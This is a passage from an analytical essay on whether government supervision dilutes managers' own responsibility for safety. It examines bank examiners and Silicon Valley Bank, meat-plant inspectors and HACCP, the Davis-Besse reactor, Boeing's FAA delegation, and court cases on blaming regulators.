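Most of the research measures the risk that remains after managers and supervisors have both acted. It can show that supervision helps on balance, but it can't rule out dilution. In the model from the previous section, adding a supervisor with a small penalty cut the manager's effort by almost half, yet fewer flaws got through. Counting only the flaws would show an improvement and miss the drop in effort.

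The thrift study comes closest to measuring managers' own behavior, because managers chose the risky loans and the accounting that made their thrifts look healthier. Kandrac and Schlusche showed that many thrifts moved into construction lending once supervisors were unlikely to object. But even these data don't separate managers who avoided such lending because they thought it unwise from those who avoided it because a supervisor would have objected.

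Hirtle and colleagues say their method doesn't show how supervision makes banks safer. They suggest that it may give a bank's risk managers more weight in internal arguments, as in the story about the overruled head of safety. Supervisors' requests for information may also lead banks to invest in better data, and supervisors may pass on good practices between banks. Another plausible guess is that examiners simply found the bad loans.

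To separate the two, a researcher would need to know what the bank did on its own. She could count the problems its staff found before the examiners did, or check whether its internal audit budget shrank when more examiners arrived. A bank whose loans improved while its own reviewers found fewer and fewer problems would be a likely case of dilution.

An older study offers limited evidence on how managers themselves behave. Smaller banks that have a state charter and belong to the Federal Reserve System alternate between state and federal examiners. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that the two kinds of examiner rated banks differently and that the difference persisted. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary of the study, banks responded to a lenient supervisor by putting off fixing problems until a stricter one arrived.

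This evidence partly supports both sides. Managers made the repairs because strict examiners were coming, so supervision made them do more. But the weakness was there all along, and managers who felt responsible for it would have fixed it without waiting for an examination. This looks more like managers working to satisfy examiners than relying on them to do the work.

The power to approve mergers can have a similar effect, because delay can ruin a deal. Tarullo thinks banks may fix problems much more diligently around the time of a merger application than after an ordinary reprimand. If so, the power works as a strong penalty that applies only occasionally, and it might barely affect a bank with no plans to merge.

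Owners could also do less because a supervisor is there. Bisetti (2023) studies how the Federal Reserve's monitoring affects the value of bank holding companies. He starts from the idea that a regulator who monitors managers may save shareholders some of the cost of doing it themselves. This benefits shareholders, but it also moves part of the job of holding managers to account from them to the government. That does no harm while the regulator keeps watching, but shareholders who are used to this may be slow to resume monitoring if the regulator stops.

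### Silicon Valley Bank

It is hard to tell from the averages why supervision sometimes goes badly wrong. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had quadrupled in size within a few years when it failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds that were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45 per cent at American banks as a whole, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

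On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise more capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank told regulators that it expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

The Federal Reserve and its inspector general each reviewed the Fed's supervision of the bank, and the Fed took the unusual step of releasing many of the supervisors' letters. Tarullo uses these documents to describe what the bank and its supervisors had done. The bank had given up its protection against rising interest rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. When its models showed too much risk, it changed their assumptions and carried on as before.

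The supervisors noticed some of the problems but were slow to issue findings or lower the bank's ratings. They looked mostly at the bank's procedures for managing its cash, and much less at whether it could raise enough cash in an emergency. They also seem to have been reassured by the bonds' safety, without considering how far the bonds' price would fall if interest rates rose. In July 2022 the bank fell short in its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of withdrawals. Its managers called the shortfall "operational" rather than "real". The supervisors may have accepted this explanation, and took no action.

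Tarullo's account does not show that the managers relied on the supervisors to control risk. The empty risk post might suggest that they did, since managers could feel less need for their own risk officer when examiners were checking the bank's procedures. But managers who neglected risk for other reasons could also have left the post empty.

It is easier to argue that the managers ignored the supervisors, or at least learned that they could respond slowly. If a supervisor raises a concern and nothing follows for months, managers will reasonably conclude that it wasn't urgent. The changed assumptions look like an attempt to mislead the supervisors, but the supervisors apparently knew about them, and the managers may mainly have misled themselves. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning sign than those changes.

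The aftermath of the failure fits the worry about shared blame better than anything that happened before it. Members of Congress, commentators, the banks' trade associations and the agencies themselves all put much of the blame on the supervisors. A representative of the largest banks was among the critics at a House of Representatives hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision". Tarullo thinks people can blame supervision for almost any bank failure because nobody has defined how safe it should make banks. The criticism of supervisors doesn't prove that the bank's managers escaped the consequences.

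### When willing leaders are not enough

Tarullo believes that current supervision will sometimes fail, even when the people in charge want it to be strict. The weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in spring 2023 had lasted for years, under agency leaders from both parties. Critics had made many of the same complaints about supervisors after the 2008 crisis and the thrift failures of the 1980s.

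Part of his explanation is political, since hardly anyone wants banks to lend less in good times. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on the risks of lending for commercial property. Banks objected, and so did members of both parties in Congress, who said it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after large losses on commercial property.

An examiner's bosses also hear far more about her being too strict than too lenient. A bank knows when she has asked for too much and can complain to them or to a friendly member of Congress. If she has asked for too little, probably nobody knows, and years may pass before the losses show it.

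The agencies have also struggled to keep up with the banks' growth. The five largest American bank holding companies had about $2.3 trillion in assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, which is more than three times as much after inflation. The number of examiners at the OCC grew by only about 27 per cent over the same period. Many of the banks' newer businesses, such as derivatives trading, are also harder to understand than ordinary loans.

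The argument about checklists starts with a hypothetical agency head who wants strict supervision. She sees that banks across the industry are rushing into a new kind of loan and tells every supervisor to look at it. This is sensible, and the next year she adds something else. After several years, the supervisors have a long list, and going through it takes up most of their time.

Superiors may reprimand a supervisor who misses something on the list of priorities, but if the bank fails because of something else, she can show that she did what they asked. Pursuing a concern of her own is riskier. Her superiors may dismiss it, and if the bank learns that they did, it may stop taking her seriously. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a bank failure outweighs these risks. They usually told him that any one failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of departing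 from the leaders' priorities are immediate. He admits that this was not a scientific survey.

The list can also make supervision more annoying without making it better. To show they are working on a listed item, supervisors may issue formal findings about small faults in it, or insist that every bank adopt the same "best practice". Banks then have good reason to complain about too much supervision, even though supervisors have not examined the real danger.

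Tarullo's argument is about supervisors, but it has a troubling implication for managers who rely on them. A bank's managers soon learn what is on the supervisors' checklist and focus their own effort there, so both groups check the same things and miss the same problems. A manager may also assume that an experienced supervisor would notice an unfamiliar risk, even though the supervisor's job gives her several reasons not to look for one.

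His evidence comes mostly from failures, as he acknowledges. Inspectors general don't write reports about failures that supervisors prevented. Reviewers who know that a bank failed will also find warning signs that were harder to see at the time. The official reviews include little about what supervisors discussed among themselves, so readers can't tell whether someone on the team raised the right concern but failed to persuade the others.

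The argument is still compatible with the studies that found supervised banks to be safer. Examiners have long experience with ordinary bad loans and can reduce them at many banks, but they may miss an unusual combination, such as safe bonds, rising interest rates and depositors who all know each other. Average loan losses would then fall, but a large bank would still collapse occasionally. Tarullo thinks supervision brings real benefits when agency leaders support it. He doesn't want to abolish it, because rules strict enough to replace it would sharply reduce lending or push lending to firms the rules don't cover.

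### Capture and what to do about it

Tarullo is only partly convinced by the common view that supervisors are slow to act because of capture. He accepts that hopes of a bank job and long familiarity with a bank sway some supervisors, but a bank that hires a former supervisor probably wants someone rigorous. In 2014, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied moves from supervision into banking and concluded that banks were mainly hiring for expertise, which they needed more when enforcement became stricter. They found less evidence that supervisors were earning jobs by being lenient.

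The economist Edward Kane's subtler explanation for the thrift disaster is that supervisors put off closing failed thrifts and hoped for the best, because a closure would have looked like an admission that the supervisors had failed too. Delay would protect their reputations until they moved to better-paid jobs. Their reluctance resembles that of an official who hesitates to punish something she once accepted. Tarullo finds Kane's explanation less persuasive for a bank that isn't yet in obvious trouble, because acting firmly early would protect a supervisor's reputation. The five states that lost their supervisors also show that closures can be late without capture, because there are too few people to carry them out.

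Rotating supervisors between firms is the usual remedy, but a supervisor who moves takes her knowledge of the firm with her, and Barr stresses that judgment based on experience takes years to develop. The experience of the thrifts, where supervisors who did not know the firms arrived in 1986, suggests that rotation is sometimes worth this loss. But the banks that put off repairs until a stricter examiner came suggest that rotation will teach managers to wait if some supervisors are known to be lenient. An agency that rotates its staff should therefore also make sure that they apply similar standards.

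Another remedy is to have people who don't deal with the bank every day do some of the work elsewhere. At Silicon Valley Bank, that distance seems to have helped Federal Reserve staff in Washington see a problem more clearly. A model they used had pointed to a possible shortage of cash at the bank. But no one had to act on the finding, and the public record doesn't explain why nobody followed it up.

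After the 2023 bank failures, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for supervisors to escalate their concerns sooner. An agency could name the officials who must consider each concern and give them a deadline. If a bank then failed, people would know which officials had failed to act on the warning. Tarullo thinks this would help a little, though it wouldn't make a supervisor raise a concern she was afraid to raise. It also wouldn't help her notice dangers she had missed.

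He doubts that supervisors should be paid according to the market price of a bank's shares and bonds, an idea that tends to return after a crisis. Investors can't price problems they can't see, and finding those problems is the supervisor's job. The bank may also fail long after the supervisor has left. He has more hope for artificial intelligence. An agency could use its own model to search public and confidential data for odd patterns, and supervisors would have to report what they did about each one. He calls this speculative. It might at least catch problems that aren't on any checklist, though the agency would still have to stop supervisors from treating the model's output as another checklist.

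After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up committees for eight American banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. The committees brought together the supervisory teams dedicated to each bank, economists and market specialists. A supervisor could raise a tentative concern there without making an official complaint, and learn whether colleagues assigned to other banks had seen the same thing. Tarullo thinks the committees made it easier to find new risks, although participants told him the process had become rather rigid even before the recent cuts. Extending it to thousands of other banks would take far more skilled staff than the agencies have.

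Supervisors can also examine one subject at many banks at once. Barr defends these examinations because they reveal risks that banks share and help supervisors judge different banks by the same standard. They also make capture harder, since a supervisor who has grown fond of one bank must explain why she treats it more gently than the others. Opponents worry that supervisors will use the examinations to force every bank into the same procedures. Each one needs specific approval under the Federal Reserve's April 2026 memo.

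Comparing banks could also help show whether supervision dilutes management's responsibility, which no agency seems to measure. Supervisors could record, for every serious problem at every large bank, whether the bank's own staff or an examiner found it first. If the share found by a bank's own staff kept falling after a supervisory team moved in, but held steady at similar banks without a team, the bank's managers would need to explain the decline.

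## What happened in meat plants, nuclear plants and aircraft factories

Bank examiners mostly read documents, ask questions and run tests. Inspectors in American slaughterhouses became much more involved in the firm's daily work, until their own agency decided they were too involved. Nuclear inspectors kept more distance. The aviation regulator let a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf, which is the reverse of placing its own inspectors inside the firm. There are fewer statistics on these industries than on banks, but investigators have written more about what managers and inspectors did from day to day.

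### Meat inspectors and the morning clean-up

A 1906 law requires government inspectors to be present while American plants slaughter animals and process the meat. They work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. When it proposed a reform, FSIS (1995) wrote that the line between its responsibility and the industry's had become blurred. It thought the inspectors' constant presence and the government mark of inspection on the meat might be partly to blame, by encouraging some plants to rely on FSIS to keep their products safe. Inspectors had a duty to stop bad meat from leaving the plant, so some managers may have assumed they could carry on with anything the inspector did not forbid or notice.

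FSIS wrote more bluntly in the final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), that its old way of enforcing hygiene "encouraged establishments to shift accountability for sanitation to the FSIS inspector". Inspectors checked that each slaughter plant was clean before it could start work in the morning. In extreme cases they led "bucket brigades" of the plant's employees through the clean-up. Plants also needed FSIS's approval for their blueprints and equipment. An inspector who runs the morning clean-up is operating a control, which is the highest of the five levels of involvement. FSIS accepted that it had in effect taken responsibility for conditions in those plants.

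This is the most direct evidence of dilution in any industry so far, because it comes from the supervisor and concerns work that managers should have done themselves. But FSIS did not count the plants that relied on inspectors, and it had a reason to describe the old arrangement unfavourably, because it wanted to free its inspectors for other tasks.

It also found that fewer than half of the plants that FSIS visited accounted for 90 per cent of the hygiene problems. Every plant had inspectors, so their presence alone can't explain why some plants were so much dirtier than others. The cleaner ones often had effective quality control and written cleaning procedures. FSIS also sent extra inspectors to the worst plants, so an inspector leading a bucket brigade may have been responding to existing neglect. The inspector's help could then have given the manager little reason to improve.

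FSIS thought the old system kept plants clean from day to day, though at a relatively large public cost. Managers did less and inspectors made up the difference. But inspectors could do this only for dirt they could see. They relied on sight, touch and smell, so managers could not count on them to find *Salmonella*, and raw meat was not generally subject to any limit on bacteria. FSIS estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry made up to 5 million Americans ill each year and killed up to 4,000.

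### What the plants took over

From January 1997 every meat plant needed written cleaning procedures that stated how often staff carried out each one and which employee was responsible. The person in charge of the site, or someone more senior, had to sign them. Staff recorded their cleaning each day and kept the records for at least six months. Inspectors no longer approved the procedures or, in most cases, the start of the day's work. They checked the records, watched the cleaning and looked at the results.

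The second part of the reform, HACCP, made plants study their own hazards. A plant that makes cooked ham, for example, might identify bacteria that survive in undercooked meat. It would then set a minimum oven temperature, measure each batch, decide what to do with a batch that falls short, and keep records. FSIS let each plant choose its controls. It even dropped its proposal to make slaughter plants treat carcasses against bacteria, and let them decide how to meet its standards.

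The standards gave FSIS a way to judge the outcome. Slaughter plants had to test for *E. coli*, which can reveal contamination with faeces, to check whether their process was working. FSIS would test for *Salmonella*, and each plant had to keep its share of contaminated carcasses below the national level that FSIS had already measured. Under the 1995 proposal, plants would have done the *Salmonella* tests too, but the final version gives inspectors a result that doesn't depend on the plant's own evidence.

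Managers also gained a reason to look for problems. A plant that found dirty conditions, corrected them promptly and properly handled any affected meat would count as complying with the cleaning rules. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 memo offers banks a similar reward for finding their own deficiencies. FSIS also planned to train inspectors to respond to problems as regulators, rather than as the plant's quality consultants or cleaners.

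Inspectors kept their power to stop work. They could put a "U.S. Rejected" tag on a dirty machine or room, and FSIS could suspend inspection, without which a plant cannot operate. If a plant's controls kept failing, FSIS said it would withhold the mark of inspection until the plant corrected the problem and took steps to prevent another. The mark had helped managers rely on the government, but now they could lose it if they did not correct and prevent problems themselves.

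Elsa Murano, then the Agriculture Department's head of food safety, explained this division in a 2002 television interview quoted by Food Safety News. HACCP gave plants responsibility, she said, but "the authority is ours". She said FSIS had taken about 200 enforcement actions the year before.

### Did the meat reform go too far?

FSIS said that companies had always been responsible for the safety of their meat, and that inspectors were there to verify it. But *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat* argues that HACCP moved responsibility for a safe meat supply from government inspectors to the industry. A critic in Food Safety News complains more narrowly that FSIS left the largest companies alone, as promised, but regularly broke its promises at small plants, which were easier to punish. If he is right, the companies that produce most of the meat received more responsibility with little threat of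 a penalty.

Another weakness was that FSIS did not at first require plants to show inspectors positive results from their own tests for bacteria in the plant, although these could have pointed to poor hygiene. Inspectors who no longer check the floors every morning need those results more than earlier inspectors did.

The inspection mark may still mislead buyers. CFA (2015), a consumer group, notes that it reads "Inspected and Passed", although inspectors don't inspect every piece of meat that people buy. This matters for management too, because customers who trust the mark have less reason to ask which companies are careful.

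John Linville, an inspector-in-charge when the rule took effect, later told FSIS that moving the burden to plants had improved food safety and public health. He is well placed to know, but by then he was one of the officials in charge of the policy.

Even a large fall in *Salmonella* after the reform wouldn't show that he was right about the cause. The limits on *Salmonella* were also new, and plants might have met them by washing carcasses more thoroughly even if inspectors had still run the morning clean-up. The timetable helps a little, because large plants had to start HACCP in January 1998, smaller ones a year later and the smallest in 2000, so a researcher could compare plants that had started with plants that had not. But the *Salmonella* limits took effect at each plant on the same day as HACCP, and the new cleaning duties took effect everywhere at once. To isolate the effect of dilution,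 a researcher would have to compare how much plants improved where inspectors had led the cleaning and where managers had always done it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at American nuclear plants in 1978. These resident inspectors observe and test, but they don't operate the plant's equipment or direct its staff. An order to shut a reactor comes from the agency, not from the inspector on site. The company that runs the plant keeps primary responsibility for its safety.

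The NRC worries about resident inspectors getting too close to the people they inspect. Under its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), an inspector may stay at one plant for at most seven years and must disclose any existing relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. The agency also discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees. The limit used to be five years. In a staff paper, NRC (1997) concluded that this limit seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective, but the agency was already planning to try seven years because it also wanted to keep their experience.

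NRC managers also check on the inspectors. According to the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, industry feedback and internal reviews had shown a need for this. As at banks, the industry will mostly complain about inspectors who are too strict.

The NRC reissued parts of its inspection manual in 2026 without changing the basic job. *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, tells inspectors to gather evidence that operators run their reactors safely and, when performance declines, to find out why before the risk becomes too great. *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), issued in June, sets rules for resident inspectors at plants that make the most sensitive nuclear fuel. It describes their work as direct observation and verification, and they also respond to accidents and other events.

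### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor. Some of the reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid, and the acid had eaten into the steel.

The operator, FirstEnergy, had plenty of warning. Its staff had filed reports about boric acid in 1996 and 1998, and the plant had videos of the lid. The inspectors had some of the same information. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the plant showed the resident inspector a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid. Congress's auditors reprinted the picture in their report, GAO (2004).

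After the discovery, the NRC appointed a task force to find out what had gone wrong. Its notes from a meeting that August, in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), include these points:

- The senior resident inspector had seen one of the plant's reports of boric acid on the lid.
- Neither the residents nor their branch chief had watched the videos.
- The NRC apparently did not follow up the reports of 1996 and 1998.
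- An inspector had known that flanges were leaking, but nobody pursued it.

These are abbreviated working notes rather than findings, but they show fairly clearly that a warning reached the inspectors and went no further. The leaking flanges may explain part of this. They were a less alarming possible source of the acid, so someone who knew about them could look at the lid and think there was nothing new to find.

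According to one note, only a branch chief and a former senior resident inspector knew about the leaks. If that is right, rotating inspectors may have hurt the agency, because the inspector who knew about the flanges had moved on.

The operator and the NRC had also made the same mistake years earlier. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that plants would find leaking nozzles before the lid suffered serious damage. The NRC agreed, so both believed they had time.

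Responsibility was probably diluted somewhat at Davis-Besse, but the evidence is thin. The operator knew at least as much as the resident inspectors, so it wasn't leaving the search for acid to them. Its managers may have taken the inspector's silence in 2000 as a sign that the lid was acceptable. They may equally have wanted to keep the reactor running and not thought about the inspector. *Davis-Besse*, by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, favours the second explanation and accuses FirstEnergy of "deliberate neglect", though it also blames weak oversight by the NRC.

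### Who took the blame at Davis-Besse

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises its explanation as three failures. The NRC, the operator and the wider industry did not learn from earlier leaks and corrosion. The operator did not ensure that safety problems at the plant got proper attention. The NRC did not put together the information it had about the plant.

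The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers there accepted all but two. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* explains that the agency set up the task force to examine NRC methods, so most of the recommendations were bound to concern the NRC. They don't by themselves show that blame moved from the company to its supervisor.

One of the notes from August does look like an attempt to share the blame. FirstEnergy had told the task force that the NRC's reactor office knew about the acid on the lid. The NRC still fined the company, reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected the problems in its organisation. Both the NRC and FirstEnergy took blame, but the NRC's share doesn't seem to have reduced FirstEnergy's much.

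The case also shows the limits of an inspector who can only observe. Even if the resident inspector had recognised the danger, he would have had to persuade his superiors at the NRC to act. Before the discovery, they had considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut for a safety inspection but then dropped the idea.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some companies do part of its work. At Boeing, a unit of company staff may approve certain designs and changes, and may sign the airworthiness certificate that confirms a finished plane is safe to fly. FAA (2026) describes the unit, whose members Boeing pays, as an independent group within the company that represents the agency.

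The main reason for this arrangement is a shortage of expertise outside the manufacturer. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Letting the firm's staff certify planes for the regulator also reverses the danger, because the regulator may start to rely on the company, even if the company still checks its planes carefully.

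Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA. Some Boeing employees represented the FAA and answered to both, though Boeing set their pay. The committee concluded that some of them had not passed on concerns they knew about.

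Congress changed the law in 2020. In October 2026 the MAX 10 became the first airliner approved under all the new requirements, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Before approving it, the FAA made Boeing improve the flight controls, including the sensor.

The FAA also took back the job of signing each new plane's certificate, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022 after production defects. So FAA staff were signing for every new MAX in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. The panel, a door plug, covered an unused exit, and the bolts that should have held it were missing.

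An FAA official had presumably approved that plane. But the certificate comes at the end of production, when the bolts behind the cabin wall are hard to inspect. The 787's defects had appeared while Boeing still signed for its own planes, so its factories had serious problems under both arrangements. Who signed probably had little to do with the defects in either case, though Boeing's workers may have become less careful because the FAA would have the last word.

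### Inspectors and a limit on production

After the blowout, the FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, as Fortune (2025) reports. The limit was by far the larger penalty, because each extra plane a month is worth tens of millions of dollars, much more than the fine. Boeing could get the limit lifted only by satisfying the FAA about the quality of its work.

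It isn't clear how much effect the limit had. For much of 2024 Boeing built far fewer than the 38 planes a month it was allowed, partly because of investigations and partly because a strike closed its factories for almost eight weeks, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The limit didn't restrain Boeing while production was that low, though its managers knew they would reach it later. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a hearing in April 2025 that Boeing would not speed up unless its production system was stable.

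The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in 2025 and, after a joint review, backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing then found the new rate harder than it had expected. In CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026), Ortberg says the company won't be stable at 47 until 2027 and will miss its 2026 target of 500 deliveries of the 737. So the FAA's consent did not guarantee that the factory was ready, and Boeing's managers still had to judge that for themselves.

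Ortberg also says that the amount of work Boeing has to redo in final assembly has fallen by 40 per cent since the start of 2025. This is the closest thing to a measure of the company's own effort, and it is encouraging, but the figure comes from Boeing itself. Extra inspectors are also only one possible reason for the improvement. Boeing had a new chief executive, its factories had spent a long time working slowly, and its staff knew how much another accident would damage the company.

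Boeing has built a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (November 2026) that the company must complete an FAA audit before it delivers planes from there.

### Giving the signature back

FAA officials had wanted to return the final signature to Boeing as early as August 2023, five months before the blowout. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that they had no objective criteria for doing so. Inspections of the 737 were turning up more problems, and the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections.

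The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns signing airworthiness certificates, switching each week. Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was about the same in Boeing's weeks as in its own, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing sign the certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes again.

This comes close to an experiment, and it does test whether Boeing's unit was approving planes without proper checks. If it had been, it would probably have reported fewer faults in its own weeks than the FAA did in the others. But the comparison can't show whether the FAA's signature had made the factory careless. Workers assemble a plane over many days, and a mechanic fitting a panel has little reason to care who will sign for the finished plane. The result would look the same if both groups missed the same faults. Boeing's unit also knew throughout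 that the FAA would compare the two groups.

Aircraft inspectors who no longer sign certificates have more time for the assembly line, which FAA (2025) gave as one purpose of the change. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said in 2026 that inspectors would look for risks earlier in the manufacturing process. They should have a better chance of seeing a missing bolt there. Meat inspectors made a similar change when they stopped approving the start of work each morning and began checking how the plant kept itself clean.

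Bedford has another aim that might be less helpful. He told Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, that he wanted "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the FAA's requirements. That does no harm if it means the FAA explains its decisions. But if it means officials help Boeing decide how fast to build, they will find it harder to blame Boeing when the pace turns out to be wrong.

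### The three industries side by side

The table covers the period when each industry's supervisors were most criticized. For Boeing, that was when the FAA signed off on each MAX.

| | Meat plants before 1997 | Davis-Besse before 2002 | Boeing's MAX factories, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of involvement | Approved the start of work; sometimes ran the cleaning | Observed and tested | Approved each finished plane |
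| Who could stop the work | The inspector or the plant | The operator, or the NRC by order | Boeing, or the FAA by refusing a certificate |
| Who paid a penalty | Plants, through rejected equipment or lost inspection | The operator | Boeing, through the production limit and proposed fines |
| The firm's own checks | Weak at some plants, where inspectors filled in; sound at others | Staff reported the acid, but managers did not deal with it | Missed the door plug; less rework since 2025 |
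| Other possible causes | The worst plants attracted the most inspection | A shared belief that leaks would show up in time | Low output, a strike and a new chief executive |

Only in meat plants did inspectors do the firm's work, and only there did the inspectors' own agency report that managers were leaving the work to its staff. That fits the view that the level of involvement matters, but the firms were also very different. Boeing and FirstEnergy were big companies with their own engineers, while some meat plants had fewer than ten employees. A plant that small may have relied on the inspector because nobody else there knew much about hygiene, and might have done so even if the inspector had only been allowed to watch.

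## Whether managers can shift legal blame to the regulator

If an official was involved with a firm that failed, its managers can try suing the government for the damage or blaming the official when somebody sues them. American courts have rarely accepted either argument when a bank or thrift has failed.

### A thrift that took the government's advice

The leading case on suing the government is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). It concerned what officials of the Federal Home Loan Bank in Dallas did at Independent American Savings Association, a Texas thrift whose chairman and largest shareholder was Thomas Gaubert. The Dallas bank had lost almost all its supervisors when it moved from Little Rock.

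In 1984 federal officials wanted the thrift to merge with a failing rival. Gaubert's other financial dealings worried them, so they asked him to give up his role in management. They also asked him to pledge $25 million in property to back his guarantee that the thrift's net worth would stay above the legal minimum. He agreed to both. Two years later the officials threatened to close the thrift unless its managers and directors left. The Dallas office recommended the replacements, including a chief executive who had once worked for it.

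The officials then became involved in the thrift's daily business. They recommended a consultant, advised on whether and when subsidiaries should go into bankruptcy, mediated salary disputes and reviewed a draft lawsuit. They never issued a formal order, but the thrift followed their advice every time. The new directors soon announced that the thrift's debts substantially exceeded its assets, and the government took it over in 1987. Gaubert sued for $100 million, claiming that the officials had been negligent and had substituted their own decisions for the directors'.

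People can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not when the employees were performing a "discretionary function". To decide whether this exception applies, a court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy dictated what the official had to do. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that public policy can guide. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that the exception stops applying once officials start to help run a business. It said that managing a bank from day to day also takes judgment, and that the officials in the case had used theirs to protect the deposit insurance fund and oversee the industry.

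The exception does not cover an official who breaks a mandatory rule, or one who causes a car crash on the way to a meeting, because his driving does not involve banking policy. In an earlier case, the government was liable after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark. If an examiner's office ran the software that blocks a bank's forbidden trades and let it break down, a court might likewise hold the government liable. If the office had instead decided to let certain trades through, the government would probably be protected.

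Justice Scalia agreed with the result but would have considered the official's role as well as the decision. Under his test, the exception protects a choice only if weighing public policy is part of that official's job. The government might then be open to a lawsuit if a junior examiner gave a bank advice on her own initiative.

After *Gaubert*, officials can take over a large part of a firm's decisions without the government becoming liable for them. The Court assumed that Gaubert's allegations were true and held that he would lose anyway, so it did not find that the officials had done a good job.

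Managers who know this have a reason to question an official's advice, because nobody will compensate them if it is bad. But refusing may be dangerous. The trial judge thought Gaubert could have refused to cooperate, but that the government would then probably have taken over the thrift sooner. The Supreme Court acknowledged that bankers tend to follow supervisors' recommendations without formal proceedings, because of the supervisors' powers, and treated this as a normal part of supervision. The law therefore offers little remedy when advice is really an order, as long as the official had a public purpose.

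### Directors who blame the examiner

When an American bank fails, the FDIC usually takes over what is left of it, including the bank's right to sue its former directors and officers. The FDIC may also have examined the bank for years, so the people it sues often reply that the FDIC's own staff were careless.

*Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Gilbert Bierman* (1993), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned Allen County Bank in Indiana. In 1981 FDIC examiners found that the bank's doubtful assets exceeded its capital and reserves, and called the situation "staggering". In February 1982 the bank signed an agreement to improve, and it signed another a year later. Between December 1982 and July 1983, it nevertheless took on loans that a prudent banker would have refused, most of them from other banks that shared some of its directors. The trial court ordered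 the directors to pay about $575,000.

One of them, Gilbert Bierman, had stopped going to board meetings after the bank's president told him he didn't need to attend but the bank wanted to keep his name. The court held him liable too. Directors had to supervise the bank, attend meetings and read the examiners' reports, and could not discharge these duties by relying solely on others, presumably including the examiners.

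The directors also argued that the FDIC could have recovered some of the money from a borrower's assets after the bank closed. The Seventh Circuit rejected this because the FDIC owes its duty to the public, a principle lawyers call the "no duty" rule. If the FDIC's mistakes reduced what the directors had to pay, the public would have to cover the difference. Some courts apply the rule to examinations before a bank fails as well as to the FDIC's handling of the assets afterwards. The D&O Diary's *Failed Bank Directors and Officers Affirmative Defenses Against the FDIC Stricken* (2013) explains this distinction.

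Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, later rejected part of the rule in *Federal Deposit Insurance v. Skow* (2013). Former managers of Integrity Bank in Georgia wanted to argue that the FDIC's conduct after the bank closed should reduce what they owed. The court found no long-established federal rule against such a defence and said it had no authority to invent one. The trial judge had already thrown out the managers' defences about the FDIC's earlier conduct as their regulator, and that decision was not part of the appeal. The court's reasoning might help a manager who blames an examiner, but the court did not decide that question.

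There is a good argument for refusing that defence. If directors could pay less by proving that an examiner had been careless, each examination would work as free insurance and would reduce the share of the blame represented by b in the earlier model. The drawback is that an agency can miss a problem, sue over it, and never have to explain its own part in court, so someone else, such as an inspector general, has to hold the examiners to account.

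### A passing grade as evidence

Even where an examiner's negligence is no defence, her opinion of the bank may show that its managers were careful. This mattered when the FDIC sued the managers of Cooperative Bank in North Carolina over 86 loans that had lost about $40 million. The FDIC said the managers had ignored examiners' warnings, but its own 2006 examination had rated the bank 2 in every category, including management, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

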